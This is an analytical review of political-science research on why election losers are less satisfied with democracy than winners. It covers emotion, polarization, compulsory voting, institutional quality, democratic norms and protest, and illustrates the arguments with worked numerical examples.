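Losing an election could make people less satisfied with democracy through emotion alone, if unhappy people give lower ratings to whatever an interviewer asks about. Motivated reasoning, people's tendency to interpret events in ways that protect their existing beliefs, could also have this effect.

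A loser may believe that their party was the best choice and that elections generally produce good governments. A defeat makes these beliefs hard to reconcile. The loser can decide that the party was not the best choice, that other voters made a mistake this time, or that democracy is not working properly. Only the last of these necessarily lowers satisfaction with democracy. Winners have no such conflict, since the result confirms both beliefs.

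Phillips and Warner (2026), in *Election Outcomes and Affective Polarization in the United States*, found that losing an election made Americans feel less warmly toward their own party, and that this may matter more than any added hostility to the other side. They studied attitudes after presidential elections and after hundreds of close subnational races. Chance largely decides who wins a very close race, so the winning and losing parties' supporters should otherwise be similar. Defeat can therefore weaken the attachment that, on this view, makes losing painful, and some losers may protect their view of the system by lowering their opinion of their party.

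Emotion and motivated reasoning predict different timing, and the policy view from the previous section makes a third prediction:

| Explanation | First days after the result | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The gap opens at once | The gap shrinks as feelings fade |
| Motivated reasoning | The gap may open slowly, as people find reasons | The gap lasts while the party is out of office |
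| Policy distance | The gap opens when people learn who will govern | The gap lasts, or grows as the government acts |

A gap that vanished within weeks of an election would support the emotional explanation. But most of Dawson's interviews did not directly follow an election, so brief joy or anger cannot fully explain the gap he found. Bäckström's results are mixed, since the quick reaction of interested winners fits an emotional account but the slow formation of a new gap does not. A lasting gap could come from either motivated reasoning or policy distance, and emotion could also sustain it if new government decisions kept making losers angry.

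If disappointment drives the gap, losers who had expected to win should be the least satisfied. *Suspicious Minds*, a paper on American presidential elections, reviews the few earlier studies of this and finds conflicting results. In Canada in 1997, surprised losers were no less satisfied than losers who had expected defeat, and surprised winners were no more satisfied than those who had expected to win. But after the Brexit referendum, Remain supporters who had expected to win were less satisfied than those who had expected to lose.

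In the 2012 American election, losers who were surprised by the result were as satisfied with democracy as other losers, but they were more likely to see the government as a threat and had less confidence in the electoral process. Motivated reasoning could explain this better than mood, because voters who did not expect to lose have more need to explain the defeat, and one way to do so is to conclude that the election was flawed.

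### Polarization and reactions to the result

If party attachment helps produce the gap, the gap should be wider among people with stronger feelings about parties. Political scientists often measure these feelings as affective polarization, which is warmth toward one's own party combined with dislike of other parties and their voters. In *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, Janssen compares affective polarization with perceived ideological polarization, which is how far apart a person thinks the parties' positions are. The two are distinct because a person can see the parties as far apart without disliking any of them.

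Janssen used panel surveys from the British general elections of 2015 and 2019, both of which gave the Conservatives a majority, to see how satisfaction with democracy changed after each election. She counted Conservative voters as winners. In 2015, winners became more satisfied and losers less satisfied on average. Polarized losers showed a significant drop and polarized winners a large rise, and both kinds of polarization had this effect. The same pattern was much stronger in 2019.

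This is better evidence than a single survey, because people who were dissatisfied all along cannot account for a change after the election. But it does not show that feelings caused the change. People who see the parties as far apart have more reason to care which one governs, so the policy view also predicts that they will react more strongly. Janssen takes the difference between the elections as a sign that polarization is becoming more important. The stakes may also have been higher in 2019, because that election largely settled whether Britain would leave the European Union on the government's terms. Social media reactions to presidential elections around the world suggest that ideological polarization may shape voters' emotions more than the presence of a populist party does.

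The two kinds of polarization are difficult to separate because each may increase the other. Ward and Tavits, in *How Partisan Affect Shapes Citizens’ Perception of the Political World*, analyzed surveys of 43 elections in 34 countries. They argue that people see parties as more extreme when they have strong positive or negative feelings about them, and that affectively polarized voters think more is at stake in elections. If so, some apparent policy disagreement begins as dislike. The reverse is also plausible, since people have reason to dislike a party whose policies they consider extreme.

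Ridge's *Enemy Mine* (2020) focuses on negative partisanship, the hostile side of party attachment. She measured it by whether people disliked a party and, separately, by whether they would never vote for it. By either measure, negative partisans were less satisfied with democracy, particularly if they rejected a major party. The winner–loser gap was also larger among them. For people who rejected a governing party, defeat was more closely tied to satisfaction, and having their own party in a coalition was associated with a larger gain in satisfaction.

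Ridge's results suggest that losers respond partly to who beat them. Of two people equally attached to the same losing party, the one who detests the new government may find the result harder to accept. Surveys that measure only attachment to one's own party would miss that difference.

Election results can also change how people feel about other parties. Gidron and Sheffer (2023) interviewed the same Israelis around the 2021 election and found evidence that people who thought they had won became warmer toward their opponents, and that supporters of parties that governed together became warmer toward one another. Researchers who measure dislike only after an election may therefore mistake an effect of losing for a cause of losers' dissatisfaction, a problem they can avoid by measuring dislike beforehand.

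### The Super Bowl, the World Cup and *The Lion King*

Elections make it hard to isolate the effect of emotion, because winning lifts voters' mood and gives them a government they prefer at the same time. Shane Singh, Patrick Fournier and Jason Roy looked for events that produce the joy of winning without any political consequences. Their 2026 study, described in the University of Georgia's *Winning feels good. Does it change how we feel about democracy?*, began with the 2022 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. Before and after the game, they surveyed people in the Los Angeles and Cincinnati regions, whose teams were playing. An earlier conference summary, *Do Emotions Drive the Link Between Winning and Satisfaction with Democracy?*, describes this part as a pre-registered panel study, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance.

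Fans of the winning team felt better after the game, but satisfaction with democracy did not change meaningfully. The researchers repeated the study around the 2022 World Cup final between Argentina and France. Emotions changed sharply, but satisfaction again stayed largely the same. In a third study, participants watched either a cheerful song from *The Lion King* or the scene in which the hero's father dies. The clips made people happier or sadder, as intended, but did not affect their satisfaction with democracy.

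The logic is easier to see if the emotional explanation is written as a product:

part of the gap due to emotion = a × b

Here *a* is how much winning an election improves people's mood compared with losing, and *b* is how much a better mood raises satisfaction with democracy. In an invented example, if winning improves mood by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving from the worst mood to the best raises satisfaction by 0.2, then emotion contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the gap. If *b* is zero, emotion contributes nothing, however much winning improves mood. Singh and his coauthors found no sign that *b* was above zero for moods caused by sport and film.

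That is strong evidence against the simplest emotional account, in which any good mood makes people rate democracy more highly. Three different sources of emotion gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one football game. A very small effect could still exist, since no survey can show that an effect is exactly zero.

Political emotion may work differently because it has a political target. A viewer saddened by a film clip of a cartoon lion has no reason to blame the electoral system, but an angry voter may blame the voting rules, the media or the other party's supporters. The film clips also produced only happiness and sadness, and anger differs from sadness. A sports fan's disappointment ends with the season at the latest, while a voter may be reminded of the result for years. Singh limits the conclusion to "irrelevant emotions."

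Researchers have nevertheless found that lucky wins by national football teams raise approval of national leaders, apparently because people judge leaders' performance by the results. But approval of leaders is a form of specific support, and may be easier to change than satisfaction with democracy.

The university's account goes further and suggests that democratic legitimacy depends more on policy results than on emotion. The three studies did not vary policy, so they support that conclusion only if there are no possible explanations besides emotion and policy. Motivated reasoning and party identity could still matter even if moods do not.

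Research on political victories also offers little support for the emotional account. *Are people more satisfied with democracy when they feel they won* (2021) tested whether people whose party enters government are more satisfied because they feel that they won the election, and found no support for this. Feeling that one has won is a judgment as well as an emotion, so this is not a direct test of joy. *Angry losers?* studied political emotion directly in an experiment that reminded partisans of an electoral loss, but it reports effects on support for violence and democratic norms, not on satisfaction.

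### When reluctant people have to vote

Compulsory voting brings people to the polls who might otherwise stay at home. If the gap depends on attachment, it should be smaller when more voters are indifferent to the parties. In *Compulsory Voting Diminishes the Relationship Between Winning and Satisfaction With Democracy*, a JOP Blog summary of his 2023 article, Singh argues that compulsory voting narrows the gap for two reasons. Reluctant voters are less likely to choose a party for its policies, so the new government's program matters less to them. They are also less emotionally invested in the result.

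Singh also tested the argument within one country, Argentina, where voting is compulsory between the ages of 18 and 69 and optional at 16, 17 and from 70 onward. He compared people just above and just below these limits after the 2019 presidential election. Voting for the winner had a weaker association with satisfaction among those who had to vote, although the difference was not statistically significant around age 70. They all faced the same candidates and the same government, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. But turning 18 changes more than the duty to vote, so the result at that age would be more convincing if the one at 70 were equally clear.

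Singh then used CSES surveys to compare countries. The association was weaker where people faced penalties for not voting, especially among those who were less likely to have voted by choice. This suggests that the composition of the electorate explains at least part of the difference. Suppose that 70 committed voters have a gap of 0.15 and that compulsory voting adds 30 reluctant voters with a gap of 0.05. If both groups contain the same share of winners, the new gap is:

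(70 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.12

The gap falls from 0.15 to 0.12 although no committed voter's satisfaction has changed. Singh suggests, optimistically, that losers' consent is more likely where the gap is smaller. But in this example the committed losers, who are the people most likely to contest a defeat, are as dissatisfied as before.

Weak party attachment could plausibly explain why the added voters have a smaller gap, but Singh's evidence does not isolate it. Weak interest in policy would produce the same pattern. Reluctant voters may also choose a party almost at random, in which case many of those counted as losers would be happy with the government. The study therefore shows that the gap depends on who votes and why, but not whether emotion or policy is responsible.

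### Whether attachment causes the gap

Attachment could widen a gap that would exist anyway, or it could produce the whole gap. Replacing "consensual" with attachment in the earlier interaction equation for institutions separates these possibilities. β is then the gap among people with no attachment to any party, and δ is how much wider the gap is among the most attached. If, to invent numbers again, β is 0.04 and δ is 0.12, the gap is 0.04 among the unattached and 0.16 among the most attached. If β were zero, only attached voters would have a gap.

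Janssen and Ridge both provide evidence that the gap grows with the strength of people's feelings about parties, which corresponds to a positive δ. The value of β is much less certain. Singh still found an association among people who had to vote, though a weaker one, and many of those people presumably had some attachment to a party.

Dislike of a party can also create a gap before anyone has lost. Ridge found that people who reject a party are less satisfied in general, and losers are more likely than winners to reject a party that governs. Some of the gap may therefore reflect long-standing hostility. Hostility cannot explain all of it, because Janssen's winners and losers moved apart after the election. Attachment thus probably enlarges the effect of losing and also accounts for part of the gap on its own, though the first claim has better support. The evidence from sport and film suggests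 that attachment works more through how people explain the result and how they think it will harm them than through passing moods.

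## The view that fair and competent government reassures losers

The harm voters expect from a government they oppose depends partly on what that government can do. Where judges are independent and officials apply the law equally, the winners cannot jail their critics, shut down hostile newspapers or keep public services for their own supporters. On this view, losers accept defeat more easily because, although they miss out on policies they wanted, they keep their rights and a fair chance at the next election.

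Unlike power-sharing, this protection does not require giving the losing parties any influence over policy. Even if one party held every cabinet post, opposition voters would still be fairly safe if courts could overrule the government and tax inspectors ignored how people had voted.

Dahlberg and Linde (2016) argued in *Losing Happily?* that the gap depends more on how well a country's institutions work than on which type it has. They looked at the quality of democracy, which includes well-run elections, and the quality of government, which they defined as how impartially a government carries out public policy. A country can have one without the other. For example, the eight post-communist democracies in their European sample scored about as well as the established democracies on elections (7.7 against 7.6) but lower on the rule of law (6.4 against 7.8).

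Dahlberg and Linde found that the gap was narrower where democracy worked well and where the quality of government was high. But European countries with good courts and honest officials also tend to be rich and to have long democratic histories, and many of them share power. As with power-sharing, a comparison between countries does not show whether the gap would shrink if a country improved its government.

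### Better government between countries and over time

Martini and Quaranta (2019), in *Political support among winners and losers*, used 162 national samples from the European Social Survey, covering 30 countries between 2002 and 2015, and measured each country's structure, process and performance separately. They measured structure with Lijphart's executives-parties dimension. Their process index combined the rule of law, control of corruption and government effectiveness, and their performance measure combined economic growth, unemployment, inflation and the government's deficit.

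They then split each measure into two parts:

value at one survey = country's average + deviation from that average

The averages show whether better-governed countries have narrower gaps. The deviations show whether a country's gap narrows when its government improves. Because this second comparison is within a country, lasting differences between countries, such as their histories, don't affect it.

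Martini and Quaranta had two competing predictions. If people judge the system by what it delivers, good government should help losers most, since winners already expect good results. If people filter the news through party loyalty, losers should ignore improvements made by a government they dislike, and the gap should widen. These are the estimates for satisfaction with democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the quality of government rises by one point on their index:

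| Comparison | Winners gain | Losers gain | Gap narrows by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.17) |
| Within a country over time | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 (−0.29 to 0.37) |

Neither prediction held. Winners and losers were both more satisfied where government scored higher, by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. The benefit to losers was still large. The average gap was 0.70, so losers in one country were nearly as satisfied as winners in a country whose government scored one point lower.

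The interval for changes over time is wide, however, and is compatible with better government closing about half of the gap or widening it by about 40%. Economic improvement also raised both groups' satisfaction over time without clearly changing the gap. Of the three factors, only power-sharing was associated with a narrower gap when countries were compared, though changes in power-sharing within a country had no clear effect.

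Some countries fit the fair-government view poorly. France and Spain had some of the widest gaps in Europe, along with Cyprus, Hungary and Croatia. Martini and Quaranta suggest that their findings may differ from Dahlberg and Linde's because the studies used different indicators, countries and years.

### When winners gain less from winning

If impartial institutions limit what winners can take, winners should gain less from victory. Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville (2023), in *Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy*, found this pattern in CSES surveys of 163 elections in 51 countries between 1996 and 2018. The winner–loser gap was narrower in well-established electoral democracies, both because losers were more satisfied and because winners were less satisfied with their victory.

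This seems to contradict the finding that good government pleases winners too. Part of the answer may be the comparison group. Dawson cites their study as an example of measuring winners and losers against people who did not vote. Winners can then be more satisfied than winners elsewhere and still have a smaller lead over abstainers, as these invented numbers show:

| Invented data | Abstainers | Losers | Winners | Winners' lead over abstainers | Winner–loser gap |
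|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker democracy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Stronger democracy | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Winners are happier in the stronger democracy, at 0.63 against 0.55, but winning makes less difference there.

Evidence on fraudulent elections is harder to fit into this account. Fortin-Rittberger, Harfst and Dingler (2017), in *The costs of electoral fraud*, expected fraud to lower satisfaction overall, but less among winners, who would get the policies they wanted anyway. That would have made the gap wider in badly run elections. They matched CSES surveys of 48 elections in 29 countries with outside ratings of how well each election was run. About 35% of the elections had problems, ranging from technical faults at a few polling stations to largely made-up results.

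People were less satisfied with democracy where elections had serious problems, except in Thailand. The Thai authorities had to rerun the vote in 62 of 400 constituencies in 2001, yet Thai respondents were among the most satisfied in the study. Surprisingly, winners were more satisfied than losers only when the election was impartial, and winning made no difference to satisfaction when there were clear signs of manipulation.

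So a narrow gap can mean either that losers feel safe or that winners see little value in a rigged victory. People may also hesitate to tell an interviewer that they opposed a government that manipulates elections, so surveys may count some losers as winners. By contrast, an earlier study reviewed by Fortin-Rittberger and colleagues found that corruption lowered satisfaction less among people who had voted for the winning party, which would widen the gap. Both results could hold if the gap is widest in flawed but competitive democracies, where winning brings large rewards and the vote still decides who wins. This explanation would need a direct test.

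### How the gap grew between 1995 and 2024

Democratic institutions have weakened in many countries since the 1990s. If strong institutions reassure losers, this weakening should have widened the gap. In his working paper of April 2026, Dawson asked whether it helps explain why the gap almost doubled.

His yearly regressions include a term for each country, which removes differences in how satisfied countries are overall, so each estimate depends on winners and losers in the same country. In a second step, he fitted a straight line through the 30 yearly gaps:

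gap in a given year = δ₀ + δ₁ × year + error

Some yearly gaps are estimated much more precisely than others, so Dawson weighted each one by 1 ÷ (standard error)². The standard error was 0.007 in 2008 and 0.043 in 1999, when far fewer people answered, so the 2008 estimate counts about 38 times as much as the 1999 one.

The trend line for the winner–loser gap rises by about 0.17 points a year on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 100, from 5.5 points in 1995 to 10.3 in 2024. Individual years vary widely around the line, from 1.3 points in 2001 to 14.5 in 2022. The trend was similar when Dawson weighted countries by population, so it does not simply reflect the small, rich countries that pollsters survey most often.

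Dawson concludes that losers account for most of the growth in the gap, because their average satisfaction fell while that of winners stayed fairly stable. One of his alternative models supports this less clearly, because satisfaction fell in both groups, by about half a point a year among losers and about 0.3 points among winners. Countries also differed. British losers became much less satisfied while British winners hardly changed. In Poland, winners became more satisfied and losers stayed about the same. American winners and losers both became less satisfied, and the gap between them shrank slightly.

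The size of the trend also depends on how the surveys identify winners. The gap grew by roughly 0.001 a year in surveys that recorded past votes and 0.003 in those that recorded current voting intentions. Voting intentions are a problem because a government supporter who becomes dissatisfied may plan to vote for the opposition next time. The survey would then count this person as a loser because of the dissatisfaction that losing is supposed to explain. The slower growth in the past-vote surveys is probably the safer estimate for actual losers.

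### How much of the growth institutions explain

Dawson next estimated how much of the growth was associated with weaker democratic institutions. He measured their strength with the electoral democracy index from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers freedom of association and expression, the right to vote, and the quality of elections.

He used a mediation analysis, which divides a trend into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that does not. Each observation was now the gap in one country in one year, and there were 892 of them. The calculation needs two regressions, both with a term for each country:

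democracy index = a × year + country term + error

gap = b × democracy index + c × year + country term + error

The part of the yearly growth that runs through institutions is a × b, and c is the rest. Within countries, the index fell by slightly more than 0.001 a year, which is *a*. The estimate of *b* was −0.36, meaning that a fall of 0.1 in the index went with a gap 3.6 points wider. Multiplying the two gives 0.00045 a year, out of total growth of 0.00165:

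0.00045 ÷ 0.00165 = 27%

That is about 1.3 of the 4.8 points by which the gap grew over the whole period. The 95% interval for this share runs from 15% to 47%, so even at the upper end, most of the growth has some other explanation.

Dawson repeated the calculation with polarization, using V-Dem's rating of how far antagonistic political camps divide a society. Polarization had risen sharply, but its relationship with the gap was weak and uncertain. It accounted for an estimated 17% of the gap's growth, with an interval from −14% to 57%. Dawson reasonably reads this as little evidence that polarization drove the growth. The result doesn't show that polarization matters less than institutions, because the interval includes the 27% estimated for institutions and values twice as high. A single score for a whole country is also a rough substitute for the feelings that Janssen and Ridge measured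 in individual voters. Dawson also tried a measure built from voters' own likes and dislikes, available for only 200 of the observations, and again found no clear effect.

The 27% figure estimates a causal effect only if nothing else changed both the institutions and the gap, which is a demanding assumption. Suppose a new populist leader fills the electoral commission with loyalists and insults the opposition on television every night. The index falls and the gap widens, but opposition voters may be reacting to the insults rather than to the change in the commission. The country term does not solve this problem, because it removes only differences between countries that stay the same over time.

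A wide gap may also cause institutions to decline, because winners who are delighted with their government may let it weaken the rules. Dawson compared the gap and the index in the same year, which doesn't establish which changed first.

The surveys also interviewed different people each time. Where parties alternate in office, the losers of 2024 may have been winners a few years earlier. Dawson's trend therefore describes whoever was on the losing side at the time of each survey, and does not show that the same voters gradually lost faith.

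### Protecting losers or satisfying everyone

Good government could reassure losers by protecting them from the winners, or it could please everyone by running trains and hospitals well. Equal gains for winners and losers fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first, because Martini and Quaranta's index combines fair courts with an effective civil service. Losers may care more about fair courts, while winners may care more about an effective civil service, since it carries out their program. The two effects could then offset each other, leaving the gap unchanged even if courts protect losers a great deal.

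Dawson's index has the opposite limitation, because it mainly covers elections and political freedoms, while his argument relies heavily on independent courts. His results therefore support the idea that losers suffer when elections and political freedoms decline, but are little evidence of whether impartial judges or tax inspectors make defeat easier to bear. Nadeau and his coauthors also studied the quality of electoral democracy. On present evidence, free elections and civil liberties seem more likely to narrow the gap than honest and effective administration, which seems to raise satisfaction among both winners and losers. The results on fraud, however, are evidence against a simple version of the claim that free elections and civil liberties narrow the gap.

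Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by surveying the same voters before and after a reform that weakens the opposition's protection but leaves public services unchanged, such as a law that lets the government appoint the electoral commission. If protection matters, losers should become less satisfied soon after the law passes, while winners' satisfaction should change little or rise. If people mainly care about competent administration, neither group's satisfaction should change much until services get worse.

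## The view that dissatisfied losers still accept the rules

People can be unhappy with how democracy works and still let the winners govern. Tomic and colleagues object that many studies, including those by Curini and colleagues and by Martini and Quaranta, equate the winner–loser gap with a lack of losers' consent. They expect some disappointment among losers in any democracy, especially where parties regularly take turns in office, and on this view the gap mostly reflects that disappointment.

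Sceptics support this view with long-standing doubts about the satisfaction question and with newer surveys that ask about democratic rules directly.

### What the satisfaction question measures

Researchers have used the satisfaction question for nearly 50 years and in more than 400 publications, according to Singh and Mayne's review, *Satisfaction with Democracy* (2023). The review lists what the question measures among the subjects that still need more work.

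Respondents have to decide for themselves what "the way democracy works" means. Baviskar and Malone point out in *What Democracy Means to Citizens* that people from different backgrounds may be rating the economy, civil liberties, public services, or law and order. Scholars also disagree about what the answers measure. According to the encyclopedia entry *Satisfaction with how democracy works*, some treat them as support for the politicians in office, others as support for the political system, and others as a summary of several attitudes. *Measuring satisfaction with democracy* (2021) cites reviews in which the question stands for at least 13 different concepts.

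In *Meaning and measurement in cross-national research on satisfaction with democracy*, Canache, Mondak and Seligson (2001) examined what the survey question about satisfaction with democracy measures, using their own 1999 surveys in Romania and El Salvador and the 1997 Latinobarómetro. They found that the answers reflected several kinds of political support at once, and that the mixture differed between people and between countries. They concluded that analysts can draw only limited inferences from the question.

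This matters a great deal for the winner–loser gap, because winners naturally prefer the government they voted for. Suppose that people arrive at an answer by weighing three things:

satisfaction = a × approval of the government + b × view of the economy + c × support for democratic rules

In an invented country, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Winners rate the government 0.5 higher than losers do on a scale from 0 to 1, and the economy 0.1 higher, but both groups support democratic rules equally. Then:

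gap = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.13

That gap is wider than the gap of about 0.10 that Dawson's trend line reaches in 2024, yet losers are just as committed to the rules as winners. In a second country with identical attitudes, people think more about the government when they answer, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the gap is 0.23. A researcher who used the gap to measure consent would conclude that losers accept defeat less readily in the second country, although the two countries differ only in how people interpret the question.

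Defenders of the question rely on much the same evidence. The encyclopedia entry describes a 1993 study by Clarke, Dutt and Kornberg, who considered satisfaction a useful overall measure because it was associated with support for the political community, the regime and the current authorities. Such a mixture is acceptable for measuring how content people are with their political system as a whole, but it cannot show whether losers recognize the winners' right to govern, because people may also report dissatisfaction over a bad economy or an unpopular prime minister.

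Linde and Ekman (2003), in *Satisfaction with democracy*, defended a narrower use of the question, as one indicator of support for how a democratic regime performs rather than a measure of the system's legitimacy. Dawson describes a similar reading as the general view among scholars today, and distinguishes satisfaction from both support for democratic principles and judgments of a particular government. This defense seems right, but accepting it concedes most of the sceptics' case. The gap is still a real difference in how winners and losers judge democracy in practice, but researchers need other evidence to connect it to consent.

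Many people who are dissatisfied with how democracy works hold strong democratic convictions. Dahlberg, Linde and Holmberg (2015), in *Democratic Discontent in Old and New Democracies*, studied these "dissatisfied democrats" across many countries. Some losers may be dissatisfied because of these convictions. For example, a voter who thinks the electoral system is unfair to small parties has a democratic reason to be dissatisfied with it.

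### Democratic norms after 35 elections

Tomic and his coauthors therefore compared winners and losers on democratic norms as well as on satisfaction. They used CSES surveys of 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021, leaving out countries that scored below 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that what the majority wants should always win out, even at the cost of minority rights, and that a strong leader is good even if the leader bends the rules to get things done.

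The researchers expected winners to agree with both more than losers did, because a government with fewer restraints can do more for its own voters, while losers need protection from it.

Winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers on a five-point scale. When Tomic and colleagues controlled for the vote share of each respondent's party, this gap fell to 0.19 points, or about 5% of the scale. It fell because supporters of large parties are more satisfied and large parties are more likely to govern. Without the control, the gap on each of the two norms was about a third as wide as the gap in satisfaction. With it, the gap was only 0.06 points, or 1.5% of the scale.

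The winner–loser gap in satisfaction was wider among people with stronger affective polarization. Among people who felt much the same about all parties, winners and losers were about equally satisfied. Among the most polarized, the gap reached about 0.5 points, mainly because losers were less satisfied. But the gap in norms was no wider among polarized people than among others. The researchers had expected hostility to erode the goodwill that helps people accept rules they would rather not follow, but they found no sign that it did.

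Satisfaction with democracy is only loosely related to support for democratic norms, so dissatisfaction is a weak indicator of which rules a person would defend. Non-voters, for example, were about as dissatisfied with democracy as losers, but about as favorable as winners to majority rule at the expense of minorities and to a leader who bends the rules.

An earlier version of the article, covering 36 elections, reported no significant difference between winners and losers on norms. In the published version, Tomic and colleagues report statistically significant but small differences. The change hardly affects the sceptical argument, which requires only that the gap in norms be small. In the five countries where some respondents answered privately online and others spoke to an interviewer, the researchers found no systematic evidence that people hid undemocratic opinions from interviewers.

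Winners and losers gave similar answers partly because neither group was firmly on one side. The average answer was 2.98 on majority rule over minority rights and 2.82 on the strong leader, both close to the middle of the scale. The small gap therefore does not show strong commitment to democratic norms. The study is good evidence that losing an election does little to change these norms, but much weaker evidence that the norms would hold in a crisis.

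The two statements also measure consent only indirectly. Losers can insist on minority rights without refusing to be governed, since democracy requires those rights as well as majority rule. Losers who believe the true majority was on their side can agree that the majority should prevail and still reject the government that took office.

Tomic and his coauthors offer two reasons why losing might have so little effect. People may hold to democratic principles even when these are inconvenient, or they may expect today's winners to lose later, so that limits on power protect everyone in turn. The second reason depends on parties alternating in power, because voters who never expect to win have less use for rules that will protect the next government's opponents, and winners who never expect to lose need little protection.

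### Reminding losers of their defeat

Post-election surveys cannot easily show whether anger about the result leads people to abandon democratic norms. In *Angry losers?*, Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026) tried to produce that anger experimentally. They recruited 705 Americans around the 2022 midterm elections, in which each major party lost one chamber of Congress, and 1,077 Democrats after Donald Trump's victory in 2024.

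Two groups read a realistic news report of their party's defeat, one with angry reactions from other citizens and the other with worried reactions, and then wrote about their own feelings. A third group read an unrelated article in the 2022 study, while in 2024 it read the same election news without the emotional reactions. The 2024 comparison better isolates the effect of emotion because all three groups received the same information about the defeat.

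Afterward, the researchers asked questions about violence and democratic norms, such as when, if ever, it was acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders, and whether politicians should draw electoral districts to help their own side. The reminders made people angrier and more worried about the result. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not increase support for violence or for breaking democratic norms.

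This counts against the idea that a burst of anger is enough to turn losers against the rules. The samples gave the experiments an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Every participant, including those in the comparison groups, had already lost, so the experiments tested the effect of additional anger rather than losing itself. They also lasted only minutes, and a party leader who repeats for months that the other side must be stopped may have more influence than a news report and a writing exercise.

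### Whether winners accept limits

The sceptical view is reassuring only if both losers and winners accept the rules. Elected governments have often weakened democracy by taking powers from parliaments and courts, and they need their own voters to tolerate it. Winners' restraint may therefore matter as much as losers' attitudes.

The small gaps in the 35-election study suggest that winning does little to reduce restraint, but research on specific violations is less encouraging. The University of St. Gallen's *The critical role of political winners in safeguarding democracy* describes three UK studies by Werner, Bertsou and Marien (2025) on how citizens respond when politicians violate democratic norms to reach a result those citizens want. People who benefited from a decision often failed to challenge an undemocratic process. Tomic and colleagues also cite case studies from Turkey and Nigeria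 in which winners were more willing than losers to let the executive gain power over other branches of the state. In Turkey, affective polarization widened that difference considerably.

These findings can be reconciled. Winners can agree that leaders should obey the rules without giving anything up, but objecting to a particular violation may mean losing a policy they have wanted for years. A survey about general principles will not identify people who believe in the rules but make an exception for their own side. The Turkish and British studies may also describe circumstances that are rare in a pooled sample of mostly stable democracies.

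Tomic and his coauthors suggest another explanation. Some winners who excuse their government's abuses may have cared little about democratic rules before they won, and winning gives them a government that can act on that indifference. Comparing winners with losers cannot distinguish these people from committed democrats who changed because they won. Researchers would have to ask the same people before and after the election. In a natural experiment in New Zealand, reported in the same article, Labour voters became more favorable to a rule-bending leader after their party unexpectedly took office, but most of the article's other tests found no such change.

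### Asking Germans what they would accept

Support for democratic norms can also look stronger than people's acceptance of particular results. In *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) measured reactions to particular results in a survey of 5,370 Germans in March 2024. Each respondent saw five invented election results, which showed the parties' seats in parliament, the governing coalition and the chancellor's party. The results varied at random within limits that kept the seat shares realistic.

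Respondents rated how acceptable they found each result on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers asked those who gave a rating below 5 how likely they would be to join a protest contesting the result, also from 0 to 10, and recorded everyone else as having no intention to protest.

Acceptability ratings were low, with 55% below the midpoint of the scale, 29% at 0 and only 9% at 10. In 23% of cases, respondents put their likelihood of protesting above the midpoint. Each person reacted to five results, so these are percentages of reactions, not of Germans. They imply that people leaned toward protest in about 42% of the cases they found unacceptable (23 ÷ 55), so even here, most rejection did not extend to protest.

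Dislike of a party affected acceptance more than attachment to one. When the party a respondent liked most went from no cabinet seats to half of them, acceptance rose by 0.69 points. When the most disliked party made the same gain, acceptance fell by 2.2 points and the likelihood of protest rose by 2.1. The number of parties in the coalition and whether the largest party governed had little or no effect, which counts against the view that institutional arrangements reassure losers. However, every hypothetical government was a majority coalition, so the survey did not compare coalitions with one-party rule.

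Supporters of the Greens reacted most sharply to the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party of the radical right:

| Supporters | Disliked party | Acceptance when it is out of government | Acceptance when it is in government | Protest when it is out | Protest when it is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | AfD | 5.52 | 2.46 | 1.39 | 4.95 |
| AfD | Greens | 5.02 | 4.42 | 2.09 | 2.63 |

If refusing to accept a result always meant rejecting democracy, Green supporters would be a greater danger to German democracy than AfD supporters. But many of them may see the AfD as a threat to democracy and would protest to defend democracy against it. Blais and colleagues acknowledge that some dissent may have democratic motives, but argue that contesting a result can still do damage, for example if a few participants turn a peaceful protest into a riot.

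The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. Someone may call a coalition unacceptable to express strong disappointment, with no thought of overturning the result. That would explain why Germans fully accepted so few results, even though defeated governments there have routinely handed over power since the Second World War. Some of the invented coalitions also combined parties that would be very unlikely to govern together. The protest question comes closer to measuring behavior, but it is easier to say in a survey that one would protest than to do it, and peaceful demonstrators can recognize a government's right to office while opposing its formation. The study shows that acceptance depends heavily on who wins, but it probably overstates how many people would refuse to recognize a government's authority.

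### Protest, violence and leaders

The main reply to the sceptics is that losing can affect what people do even if it leaves their principles unchanged. Anderson and Mendes linked election results to people's readiness to protest in their article *Learning to Lose* (2006). Blais and his coauthors cite it for their expectation that people protest less when their party does well. Opposition voters have an obvious reason to protest, since they have less influence in government. But most protest is a normal part of democratic politics. Protest counts against consent only when protesters want to stop the winners from taking office or governing at all.

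The attacks on the United States Capitol in 2021 and on government buildings in Brasília in 2023 did cross that line. In both cases, the attackers supported a defeated president, but most of his voters stayed at home. An average taken across all losers is almost useless for predicting such events. Suppose that a losing candidate has 50 million voters and that one in 10,000 would join an attack. Those 5,000 people would be enough to overwhelm a lightly guarded building, but a survey of 1,500 of the candidate's voters would most likely include none of them.

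This seriously limits how reassuring the 35-election study is. But it does not make the satisfaction gap a good measure of consent, because average satisfaction is just as poor at detecting a few thousand violent people.

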